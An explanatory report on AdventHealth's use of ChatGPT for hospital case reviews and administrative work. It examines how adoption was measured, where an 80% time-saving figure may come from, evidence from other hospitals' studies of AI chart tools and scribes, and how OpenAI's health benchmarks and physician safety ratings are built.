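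The closest test involved much more automation than AdventHealth's use. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 75 simulated cases, some of them an insurer's utilization reviews. For those, the agent had to take in a request, check it against the insurer's policies, carry it through the nurse's and physician's stages and issue a decision. The best system overall, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of the utilization reviews, and one using GPT-5.5 completed 32%. The scoring was strict, since an agent had to pass every required check, and newer models may well do better. The model's task at AdventHealth is also much easier, because it writes a draft for a doctor, who makes the decision.

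In the test, the Claude system completed 44% of the utilization reviews at least once in three attempts, and 40% all three times. It mostly failed the same cases each time, so running a review again would have revealed few of its mistakes.

### Where the chart or the rule runs out

Reading the record more carefully can't make up for missing documentation. If the treating doctor wrote only "admit for heart failure", the record contains no stated expectation. The model might supply a plausible one from the diagnosis, but that would be a fabrication, even if the doctor had been thinking exactly that. The model should point out the gap so that the physician advisor can ask the treating doctor. A polished rationale doesn't help much, because Medicare's reviewers look for support in the medical record.

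Software can include that response as an option. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a bill-checking system with "insufficient documentation" as a separate outcome, so the model does not have to choose between yes and no. The system applies fixed rules where it can and uses the language model only to judge whether the text supports each item on the bill. A similar tool for admissions could count midnights from the timestamps in the chart, which would probably have prevented the error in the invented case. OpenAI did not mention whether AdventHealth has a tool like this.

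Conflicting notes are harder to summarize. An emergency doctor may expect the patient to go home the next day while a heart specialist plans three more days of treatment. A summary that blends the two notes, or keeps only the more recent one, hides the disagreement that the physician advisor most needs to see. The model can quote both notes with their times, but someone has to find out which doctor was responsible for the admission and what that doctor knew.

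Doctors could reasonably disagree about some cases even when the chart is complete. RACmonitor's *Understanding the Finer Points of the Two-Midnight Rule* points out that neither the regulation nor Medicare's manual specifies how certain the doctor must be of a second midnight. A 51% chance might or might not be enough, and a model can't look up the threshold because CMS never set one.

Older prediction software doesn't answer the question either. Becker's Hospital Review carried an enthusiastic article about a model that estimates early in a stay whether the patient will end up as an inpatient. When the model predicted inpatient care, it matched the patient's status at discharge in 86% of cases. But that status partly reflects what hospital staff had decided. If they had been too generous or too strict with admissions, a model could score well by predicting the same mistakes.

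RACmonitor's *The Two-Midnight Rule* describes a borderline case in which a doctor orders a heart ultrasound on the patient's second day, and the note implies that the patient can't leave until it is done. The stay may then cross a second midnight. That midnight supports an inpatient admission if the patient needed hospital care that night, but probably doesn't if the patient was well enough to have the scan later as an outpatient. The model can find the order and the note, but the physician advisor may have to call the treating doctor to learn why the patient stayed.

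## How did AdventHealth spread its use, and what does the 80% figure measure?

AdventHealth spread ChatGPT by treating its use as a goal in itself. It set targets for how many messages staff send per working day, and colleagues in the same department taught one another. What the 80% figure measures is unclear, because OpenAI published it without a sample, a baseline, a period or a list of tasks. The only numbers in OpenAI's account that produce 80% come from a hypothetical example.

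### How AdventHealth got people to use it

The rollout had to reach the employees who were already experimenting with chatbots and the many who, in Purinton's words, "weren't sure how to use AI effectively in their daily jobs". He said in the interview R1 published that people were getting value from AI in their everyday lives and had come to expect the same at work.

According to OpenAI, AdventHealth's leaders decided against isolated pilots because they thought these would not lead to meaningful change. "We made a decision early on to treat adoption as the product," Purinton said. A decent argument for this, which OpenAI didn't spell out, is that pilots tend to attract volunteers, so a successful one is weak evidence about people who wouldn't volunteer. OpenAI also described how AdventHealth evaluates pilots, so AdventHealth still runs some. Presumably these now test particular tasks within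 a general rollout.

AdventHealth relied on peer groups instead of large central training programs. Finance staff worked together, as did HR staff, sharing prompts (the instructions a user types) and ways of working. This makes sense for a tool with so many uses, because a prompt that turns budget notes into a report is of little use to a recruiter. Peer groups can also pass on bad habits, such as using a prompt that produces a confidently worded summary with no references to the patient's chart. OpenAI did not mention whether anyone reviews the shared prompts.

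To track progress, AdventHealth counts messages per user per business day. If 50 HR employees send 4,000 messages over 20 working days, the result is four. Managers regularly review the trend and compare it with targets, as they would for any other operational measure. Leaving out weekends and holidays means that a week with a public holiday doesn't look like a loss of interest. The measure suits office departments better than wards, where many people work weekends.

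OpenAI did not define "user", and the definition can greatly change a per-user figure. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for the product AdventHealth used first, distinguishes people who have an account, people who have ever sent a message, and people who sent at least one in the past week. Suppose 1,000 employees have accounts and 400 of them send a total of 4,000 messages a day. That is four messages per account or ten per active user. If half of the active users then stop and the rest send 3,600 messages a day, the figure per active user rises to 18, even though 200 fewer people use the tool.

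### Is a message count a good target?

Purinton argues that adoption needs managing because the hardest part of AI in health care is getting people to use it safely, consistently and at scale. A daily usage count shows within weeks which departments have stalled. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made a similar point about companies in general, saying that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

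Luria was commenting on Amazon, where the incentive seems to have backfired. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Amazon had told them the numbers would not affect performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

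There is no public evidence of anything like this at AdventHealth. OpenAI wrote that AdventHealth has targets but did not say whether they apply to individuals or only to departments. Department targets would give each person less reason to inflate the count. In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators can export a file with each user's message total and rank, which could be used to make a leaderboard.

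Even if everyone is honest, a message count measures how much people use the tool, not how much it helps them. A physician advisor who gets a good chart summary on the first try may send one message, while one who has to ask for three corrections sends four and looks like the better adopter on AdventHealth's measure. The count could also fall as the software improves, because newer models can do much more work in response to a single message.

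In its *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026), OpenAI describes messages per weekly user as often a sign of depth and advises administrators to find out which tasks are behind the volume. It also warns that a result above the industry benchmark does not automatically mean adoption is healthy. The company was less cautious in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), where it treated an eightfold rise in message volume as evidence that business use is deepening.

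Purinton answers the objection by saying that AdventHealth measures time per task, turnaround time and the number of cases handled separately from adoption. AdventHealth is right to keep these measures apart, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that adoption, perceived workload, logged time and safety did not consistently improve together.

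That answer is limited to the second set of measurements, though. OpenAI describes the throughput measures as a way to evaluate pilots, while the message count seems to cover everyone with an account. The published material gives no measured times for a finance team that uses ChatGPT to draft plans, for example. AdventHealth could test the link between message volume and time saved by checking whether the departments or hospitals with the largest rise in messages also had the largest fall in time per task. Neither company has published such a comparison.

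### Where the 80% might come from

The 80% figure appears near the top of OpenAI's story, under the heading "Results", but not in the text below. OpenAI wrote that care teams are "reclaiming hours each week" but did not say how many hours or how many people.

The only numbers that match the 80% figure come from Purinton, who said that "if you take a 10-minute task and make it two" and do that a thousand times a week, the result is real capacity. Going from ten minutes to two is an 80% cut, and OpenAI also gives 10 minutes as the time for a typical case review. This suggests that AdventHealth measured case reviews and found that they now take two minutes.

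That is probably the best guess about where the 80% comes from, but it is an inference that neither company has confirmed. Purinton's other remark about a 10-minute review also starts with "if", and OpenAI calls shorter reviews "the goal" in utilization management. If AdventHealth had measured a fall from ten minutes to two, it would have had good reason to say so directly. The 80% could also be the best result from several pilots, a figure for some other task such as drafting policies, or an estimate by staff.

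Becker's Hospital Review blurred the difference between Purinton's example and the 80% figure. It put the example directly after its own broader version of the 80% claim, so a reader would take the example's times of ten minutes and two minutes as the measurement behind the figure. AdventHealth's own article about Purinton's predictions for 2026, by Tuparov, contains no percentage.

A literal 80% cut in all administrative work looks unlikely given OpenAI's wider data. Business users in its enterprise report said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day. If that were an 80% saving, the tasks would have taken only 50 to 75 minutes a day without ChatGPT. That is plausible for a few tasks that suit ChatGPT, but hard to believe for the whole workload of people in finance or HR, whose jobs are largely administrative.

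### Staff reports and timestamps

OpenAI wrote that AdventHealth relies on EHR timestamps and other system data "rather than self-reported estimates". Purinton said that AdventHealth can see the improvement in exact minutes and whether it is statistically significant. But OpenAI's story doesn't include those figures. It lists gains that "teams report", including faster turnaround and fewer rounds of rework. These gains appear to be self-reported, although the teams may have taken them from the logs.

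The preference is sound, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants expected AI to make simple mental tasks much faster. The tasks took about as long with AI as without it, though they felt like less effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports the same bias. People predicted that tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Trying the AI first did not correct the bias, and people who had done so agreed more strongly that it was faster.

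Those tasks were small compared with reviewing dozens of clinical notes, where AI could save much more reading. But the same gap between perceived and measured time savings has appeared with chart summaries. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, most of the clinicians reported saving time, while the logged review time per visit fell by only 18 seconds, or 9%.

Timestamps are also an imperfect measure of time, because analysts have to turn logged events into minutes. They have to decide which activity each click belongs to and how to treat the gaps between clicks. If the log shows no clicks for three minutes, the doctor may be reading a long note or may have left the room. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that turned events into minutes, and only eight reported any check that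 the measure was valid.

One common solution is to count only active time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* used logs with a cutoff of five seconds without activity. Such a strict cutoff could miss a lot of quiet reading, which is a large part of case review. It would then understate how long reviews took before ChatGPT, and therefore how much time was saved.

A bigger problem works in the other direction. Audit logs miss work done outside the EHR, as *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* acknowledges about its own data, and in May ChatGPT for Healthcare was a separate workspace. Unless AdventHealth had built it into the record system, the minutes an advisor spent there would not appear in the EHR log. In this invented example, the log shows an 80% saving when the true saving is 40%:

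| Part of the review | Minutes without ChatGPT | Minutes with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chart in the EHR | 7 | 1 |
| Copying text, prompting and reading in ChatGPT | 0 | 4 |
| Recording the decision in the EHR | 3 | 1 |
| Actual total | 10 | 6 |
| Total in the EHR log | 10 | 2 |

AdventHealth could avoid this by measuring from when an advisor opens a case to when the decision is entered in the record. That would include time in ChatGPT, but also phone calls and breaks. Rule and colleagues found that 12 of the 70 studies that measured durations timed the interval between two fixed points. OpenAI did not say which method AdventHealth uses, or which timestamps apply in finance and HR, where most of the work doesn't involve a patient's chart.

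OpenAI's story describes one physician who no longer spent evenings on documentation, but it doesn't give any hours. Doctors call such work "pajama time", and Epic has a standard measure with that name. It covers use of the record between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. on weekdays, plus weekend time outside scheduled appointments. A hospital that uses Epic could publish the average for all its doctors before and after a rollout.

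### What would have caused the change

A fall in logged minutes may not be due to ChatGPT alone, because AdventHealth tries to repair a process before adding AI to it. "You need strong processes that are worth automating," Purinton told Tuparov. This is sensible management, but if a department drops a redundant form in March and starts using ChatGPT in April, the difference between February and May includes the effects of both changes.

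Doctors may also choose when to use the tool. According to the emergency department study, physicians may have used the AI scribe mainly for patients they expected to be straightforward. If AdventHealth's advisors use ChatGPT for simple cases and read the difficult charts themselves, the reviews with ChatGPT will be shorter even if it doesn't save time.

Statistical significance doesn't solve either problem. It only means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. With thousands of reviews, tiny differences pass the test. If review times typically vary by about five minutes around the average, 2,000 reviews before the change and 2,000 after are enough to make a difference of 20 seconds significant. (Reviews by the same doctor resemble one another, so the real requirement is somewhat higher.)

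### Working through the arithmetic

In Purinton's example, saving eight minutes a thousand times a week comes to about 133 hours. Taken at face value, that is a useful amount of time, equal to the working week of three or four full-time employees. But it is small for the system as a whole, averaging less than five seconds a week for each of AdventHealth's 105,000 staff.

The saving also depends heavily on what the remaining two minutes include. The advisor still has to get the chart text to the model, read the draft and check it. If the two minutes don't include checking, and checking takes another three, the review takes five minutes and the saving drops to 50%.

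Cutting case review time by 80% would reduce the total time spent on "administrative tasks" by less than 80%. If case review takes up 30% of someone's administrative time, the total would fall by 24%. Even eliminating case review would lower it by only 30%. For the total to fall by 80%, ChatGPT would have to shorten nearly everything else as well, including meetings and phone calls.

| Assumption | Time saved | Hours per 1,000 reviews |
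|---|---|---|
| Review falls from 10 minutes to 2 | 80% of review time | 133 |
| Checking adds 3 minutes | 50% of review time | 83 |
| Review falls to 2 minutes and is 30% of administrative time | 24% of administrative time | 133 |
| Checking adds 3 minutes and review is 30% of administrative time | 15% of administrative time | 83 |

The time needed to check a model's work limits how much time it can save, and a better model can't remove that limit by itself. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. He applies it to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review someone else's attempt. Even an instant draft would therefore save at most 73% of the time if an expert reviewed all of it.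 The cap on case review could be higher, since an advisor may need to verify only a handful of entries, but an 80% saving with proper checking is still a demanding claim.

The meaning of the 80% figure also depends on which average it uses. Suppose that nine out of ten reviews are simple and fall from five minutes to one, while the tenth is complicated and falls from 55 minutes to 44. The average review took 10 minutes before. The typical review is now 80% shorter, so an 80% figure would be accurate, but the total time for all ten has fallen from 100 minutes to 53, a saving of 47%. Lijo recommends reporting the reduction in total time because that is usually what managers want to know.

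He also recommends reporting time saved alongside any extra errors. An advisor who skips the checking looks fastest, but someone else has to fix the mistakes later. The break-even time for fixing an error is the minutes saved per review divided by the added risk of an error. If ChatGPT saves eight minutes per review but leads to one more wrong decision per 100 reviews, it saves time overall only if each mistake takes less than 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, to fix. With five more per 100, the limit is 160 minutes. Time is an incomplete measure, because a wrong status can also leave a patient with the bill for a nursing facility.

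### What a sound report of the figure would contain

A reader should be able to tell from the report what AdventHealth timed and what it compared. Drawing on Lijo's checklist and the recommendations of Wang and Wang, a sound version would give:

- the tasks behind the 80%, and the share of administrative time they take up
- the number of staff and cases that were eligible, how many involved ChatGPT, and how many people tried it and stopped
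- the dates of the baseline, and whether staff already had ChatGPT Enterprise by then
- results over the same weeks for a comparable group without the tool
- the points at which the clock starts and stops, with time in ChatGPT and time spent checking included
- the type of average, with a margin of error that allows for differences between doctors
- the error rate in finished reviews with and without ChatGPT, as judged by someone who doesn't know which is which

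Wang and Wang add that hospitals should check whether work has moved to other people. If a case manager now spends four minutes collecting notes to save an advisor eight, the hospital saves four minutes overall.

Of these items, AdventHealth is least likely to have a comparison group, because it chose to roll the tool out widely. It could still create one when it introduces a new function, by starting at a random half of its hospitals a month or two before the rest. The timing data should be easier to provide, because if AdventHealth can track the minutes as precisely as Purinton described, it could publish the number of reviews and the average time before and after without collecting anything new.

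## What have other hospitals found when they measured the time saved?

Other hospitals have measured time savings from similar software, all smaller than 80%. In the trial most similar to the work of AdventHealth's physician advisors, staff at Duke Health finished chart-review tasks 38% faster with a language model. Ambient scribes, a different product, often cut the time doctors spend writing notes by about 10%, but they have much less effect on doctors' total working time.

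### Questions and summaries from a patient's chart

Duke built Scout, a tool that searches a patient's whole record and answers questions about it, linking each claim to its source entry. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a test with 20 staff, including doctors, nurses and transplant coordinators. Senior physicians in seven specialties each designed a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion by specialists, and chose 10 charts for it. Every participant did five cases with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order.

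A typical case took 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a saving of 37.6% (margin of error 31% to 44%). Those times include typing the question and waiting for the answer. The researchers told participants to verify their work. Physicians who didn't know which tool had produced each result rated the Scout work as no less accurate and somewhat more complete, so participants don't seem to have saved time by being careless.

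The trial closely matches AdventHealth's case reviews. The baseline time is almost the same as the 10 minutes OpenAI gives for a typical review, and the participants, like physician advisors, were reading about patients they didn't know. But Scout saved them less than four minutes per case, compared with the eight minutes assumed in Purinton's example.

The trial was also small and tested Duke's own product. Participants knew when they were using Scout and seem to have reported their own times. Gao and colleagues think the real savings may be larger, because some everyday tasks, such as filling in long registry forms, take much longer than the ones they tested. That is plausible, but the trial didn't measure the savings on those tasks.

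Stanford's experience suggests that it matters how the chart reaches the model. Its first tool, SecureGPT, was a separate web application where staff had to paste in the chart text. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that pasting limited the tool's use for long summaries. Stanford then built ChatEHR, which opens inside the health record and loads the patient's history itself. If AdventHealth's advisors still have to copy text into ChatGPT, their time savings are probably closer to those of SecureGPT's users than to those of ChatEHR's.

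Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat function to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025. Over about the next three months, 1,075 people trained and became routine users, but only about 100 used it each day.

Stanford values the time these users save at about $2.2 million a year. Nobody timed the searches, so Stanford assumed that each of roughly 300 queries a day saves 10 minutes and that a doctor's time is worth $120 an hour. If a query saved only 3.6 minutes, as Scout did for a whole task at Duke, the value would drop to about $800,000. Even at 10 minutes per query, the total is 50 hours a day, or 26 seconds for each of the 7,000 clinicians who could use the tool.

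According to VentureBeat, Stanford's chief information officer, Michael Pfeffer, said that emergency physicians in an early pilot spent 40% less time reviewing charts when handing over patients. That is close to the Duke result, but an executive's remark about a pilot is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

### Discharge summaries

Stanford also tested a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened during the stay. For 10 weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts for their patients every morning by secure email. They could ignore the drafts, but they used more than half of them.

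Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that physicians thought they were saving more than 10 minutes per discharge summary, but EHR logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Only seven of the physicians had earlier data to compare with, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think checking an AI draft simply felt like less effort than writing a summary from scratch.

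April Liang, a physician who co-wrote the study, said she hadn't saved much time herself. She still valued the drafts because one of them pointed out a patient's anemia, a benefit that measuring time wouldn't capture. The anemia had little to do with the hospital stay, but the patient's regular doctors needed to know about it.

The percentage of time saved was higher for a much shorter document. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared 300 notes that emergency physicians wrote unaided with 300 they wrote with a model's help, covering the same 50 cases. The median writing time fell 54%, from 69.5 seconds to 32. The saving is less than 40 seconds per note, so a doctor who writes 20 notes in a shift would save about 12 minutes.

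These hospitals were testing tools built for their own purposes, so results from other customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare would be a closer comparison with AdventHealth. Sheba Medical Center in Israel could eventually provide them. In July, Pennic (2026) reported in *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI* that the hospital was starting OpenAI's first hospital-wide rollout of the product outside the United States.

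### Checking charts against criteria

Independent timings of utilization management are hard to find. Xsolis, a company that sells software for this work, reports that nurses' initial reviews fell from 15 minutes to 4.7 at one customer, a 69% cut. Suppliers tend to publicize their best results, so other hospitals may save less. The figure also covers only the nurse's first review, which comes before a physician advisor sees the case.

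Some of Stanford's other uses of ChatEHR are similar to utilization management because they compare many charts with a fixed set of criteria. Stanford calls these uses automations, and they run the same instructions on each chart without anyone typing a question.

One automation looks for patients who could move to a unit for less ill patients. Shah and colleagues estimate that it spares case managers from reading about 120 charts a day, which would take roughly four hours at two minutes each. But they write that those hours "do not translate directly into additional work completed", because saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for another task. They value the labor saved at about $100,000 a year, and the extra hospital capacity from moving these patients at more than $2 million.

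The Shah Lab, a research group at Stanford, lists results for several other automations:

- Staff who monitor infections after surgery have 40% less chart review to do.
- Sorting referrals at a contact center takes 17.7% less time, and the backlog has fallen from five days to two.
- An automation that screens 600 charts for patients who may qualify for hospice care avoids 18 to 20 hours of work a day.

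The referral result is the most convincing because the contact center's output also rose, by 17.8%. If staff had spent every saved minute on more referrals, output would have risen by about 21.5%, so they seem to have spent most of the saved time that way. The hospice figure is harder to interpret because it counts as a saving only if Stanford would otherwise have paid people to read 600 charts a day. A hospital without the software might well have screened far fewer.

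### Ambient scribes

Ambient scribes have the strongest evidence, including randomized trials, but they do a different job from ChatGPT for Healthcare at AdventHealth. A scribe listens to a visit and drafts a note, while a physician advisor works from a chart that other people have already written. In both cases, a clinician has to check a draft.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that randomly divided 238 outpatient physicians into three groups. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use a product called Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the third group, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%. DAX made no significant difference.

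The UCLA physicians used their scribes in only about three visits out of ten. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it would amount to roughly a third of the note-writing time in each one. That estimate is probably too high, because doctors could choose the visits that suited the software. Still, a modest average across all visits can understate the effect in those where doctors use the software.

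In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to start using Abridge's scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the main time result as 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less documentation a day.

That result held up when the researchers checked their data for errors. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that converting the logs to a standard eight-hour day had created some false extreme values. After they removed the most extreme 0.5%, practitioners still saved about 20 minutes a day on notes. But with the top 3% of values removed, the saving in after-hours work was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

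The Wisconsin participants had all agreed to use the software, and they typically used it for about 70% of their notes. This may partly explain why they saved more time than the UCLA physicians. As the hospital system expanded the program, the number of practitioners using virtual scribes (usually people who write notes remotely) fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomized. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, and compared how the two groups' time changed over the same period. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation (10%) and 13 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (3%). Their after-hours work did not change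 significantly, and they saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

These numbers are easy to misread. The full headline of 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* wrongly ends with "per encounter", which makes the saving look many times larger than it was.

Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the EHR, such as answering messages, following up test results and checking notes for accuracy. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more documentation time, about 27 minutes, but only 32% of those with a scribe used it that often.

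EHR logs can miss work done outside the EHR, so for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had five trained observers time nine clinicians during 169 consultations at a hospital in Singapore. Documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Clinicians also spent more of the consultation looking at the patient, but the total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork after the visit, did not change significantly.

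### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. Early studies found that doctors felt less strain but saved little or no time. The doctor still has to read the patient's message and now the draft as well, which can cancel out the time saved on typing.

Suppose a reply takes 60 seconds to write and a draft takes 20 seconds to read. If the doctor can send one draft in three unchanged and has to rewrite the others, the average reply still takes 60 seconds. If half the drafts are usable, the average falls to 50 seconds, a saving of 17%. Better models could therefore help a lot by making more drafts usable, for a saving of up to 67%.

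Later research, reported by 2 Minute Medicine in October 2026, also linked physicians' edits to AI-generated messages with differences in how long replies took. An average for a whole hospital could easily hide those differences.

### Why the results differ so much

Studies that ask people how much time they saved tend to get larger numbers than studies that use logs. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of data for 79 volunteers at Hawaii Pacific Health. Before the pilot, 25 of them said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterward only six did. But logs showed that the scribe's most frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, and the drop of less than four minutes in their evening and weekend work could have been due to chance.

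The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered all 79 people and the logs only the 45 who used the scribe most. But that difference should have made the logged savings look larger, so it can't easily explain why they were smaller.

*The Daily Dose* (2026) studied automatic chart summaries for cancer specialists. The staff's own estimates added up to about 560 minutes saved a day across the whole group. Individual estimates varied widely, and people who reported saving time did not always spend less time reviewing charts.

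A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the time saved if everyone was getting faster anyway. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of earlier research, includes a study of 3,442 physicians. Those who used a scribe cut their time in notes by 30 seconds per visit, from 5.3 minutes to 4.8. But physicians without one also got faster, going from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. Subtracting their improvement leaves about 12 seconds per visit that might be due to the scribe. AdventHealth has not published data for a comparison group, so outsiders cannot make the same correction to its 80% figure.

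The measured saving also depends on which users are counted. The same review describes a study that found a 28.8% cut in documentation time, but only among 19 clinicians who used their scribe in more than 60% of visits. The software probably suits the work of many of these clinicians, and those it didn't help may have stopped using it. The result is therefore a poor guide to what will happen across a whole hospital system, though a reasonable one to what an enthusiastic user can expect.

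"Up to" figures have a similar problem. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work there also fell, by up to 16.6%. Both figures are the top of a range, and most users presumably saved less. Chart closure time also doesn't measure how long a doctor spends working on the chart. A doctor who finishes a note at noon instead of 5 p.m. has closed it five hours sooner, even if writing it took just as long.

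### Could AdventHealth still have saved 80%?

An 80% cut would be larger than any of these results, including the one Xsolis reports, but it isn't impossible. Most of the studies tested software from 2024 and 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Case reviews may also suit a language model better than the average clinical task, because they involve a lot of reading and a short written result.

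A tool can also greatly reduce the time spent on one task while changing total working time only slightly. The clearest example is *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated primary care visits. Using a scribe cut documentation from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, a reduction of 69.1%. If the rest of the visit had stayed the same, visits would have been about 28% shorter. They were somewhat shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Either clinicians spent much of the saved time on other things, such as editing the draft, or the study was too small to detect the change.

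Several of the scribe studies measured both a narrow task and something broader, and the broader result was always weaker:

| Study | Change in the narrow task | Change in the broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* | Documentation's share of the visit down 69.1% | Length of visit: no significant change |
| Harvey and colleagues, frequent users | Time in notes down 21% | Evening and weekend work: no significant change |
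| Tan and Heng | Documentation time down 15% | Total time per patient: no significant change |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Documentation time down 10% | Total EHR time down 3% |

Clinic doctors like these spend much of the day with patients, so faster notes can change only part of it. Faster reviews should have a much larger effect on a physician advisor's day, because reviewing cases can be most of the job.

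An advisor who does 24 reviews a day at 10 minutes each would spend four hours on them. Cutting that time by 80% would free more than three hours, or 40% of an eight-hour day. A 38% cut, as in the Duke trial, would free about an hour and a half. A doctor who does only two reviews a day would save 16 minutes even at 80%, which would be hard to notice amid other day-to-day changes.

If AdventHealth's full-time advisors really have cut their reviews from 10 minutes to two, the change should be obvious without careful timing. They could handle up to five times as many cases in the same hours, or AdventHealth could give them a lot of other work. AdventHealth already tracks the number of cases handled, so it could check by comparing how many each advisor completed per working hour before and after the rollout.

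## How accurate is it, and what does clinician review catch?

In OpenAI's tests, physicians rated about 99% of ChatGPT's health care answers and actions safe. Neither OpenAI nor AdventHealth has published an error rate for the case reviews that AdventHealth's physician advisors do with ChatGPT. The best evidence from real care comes from clinics in Kenya, where an OpenAI model improved clinicians' notes and plans but had no clear effect on patients' health. Clinicians there often failed to act on the model's good advice.

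### What a HealthBench score measures

HealthBench is OpenAI's main public test of how models handle health questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, or roughly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer follows instructions.

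A second model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets. The score compares the total points for those criteria with the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

Suppose a nurse asks about a patient whose leg has swollen after surgery, and a rubric gives the answer 10 points for advising an urgent check for a blood clot, 5 for asking about breathlessness, 3 for naming the right scan and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the other criteria but doesn't convey the urgency scores 50%, even if every sentence in it is true. An answer could also meet all four criteria and score 100% while giving the wrong dose of a blood thinner, because the rubric doesn't mention doses. OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-5.2's results in January, writing that the scores "should not be interpreted as percentage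 accuracy".

Bad answers are also hard to see in an average score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Newer models have probably improved on these 2025 ones. But doctors usually ask once and work from the answer they get, so bad answers matter more than they appear to from the average.

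HealthBench is still better than earlier tests. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that models now score close to 100% on multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes him calling the new test a step in the right direction. HealthBench is less informative about AdventHealth's best-known use, because answering a question in a conversation is different from finding the facts that matter in dozens of repetitive notes.

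In April 2026 OpenAI reported results on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' work. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. The product around the model therefore added about 11 points, and a hospital can't assume that its own setup will match either score. The article also notes that OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it built the test and graded its own models on it.

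### OpenAI's physician ratings

OpenAI has also asked physicians to judge its products' work directly, and these results look much more impressive.

| Test in 2026 | What physicians assessed | Rated safe | Not rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, ChatGPT for Clinicians | 6,924 conversations from doctors' everyday work | 99.6% (safe and accurate) | About 28, if each conversation counts once |
| September, connected patient records | 27 clinical uses, with 4,363 ratings | 99.1% | About 39 ratings |
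| November, computer-use agents | 325 simulated inbox tasks | 99% | About 3 tasks |

The September test is the closest to AdventHealth's chart summaries. OpenAI named only four of the 27 uses it tested: preparing for a visit, building a timeline of a patient's care, reviewing medications and writing handoff summaries. None of the four is a payment review. OpenAI did not say who chose the cases, whether the charts belonged to real patients, or what made a response "safe".

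A safety rating depends heavily on how "safe" is defined. The draft in the invented heart failure case recommended the wrong status, but a physician who was asked only whether it could harm the patient's treatment might well have rated it safe.

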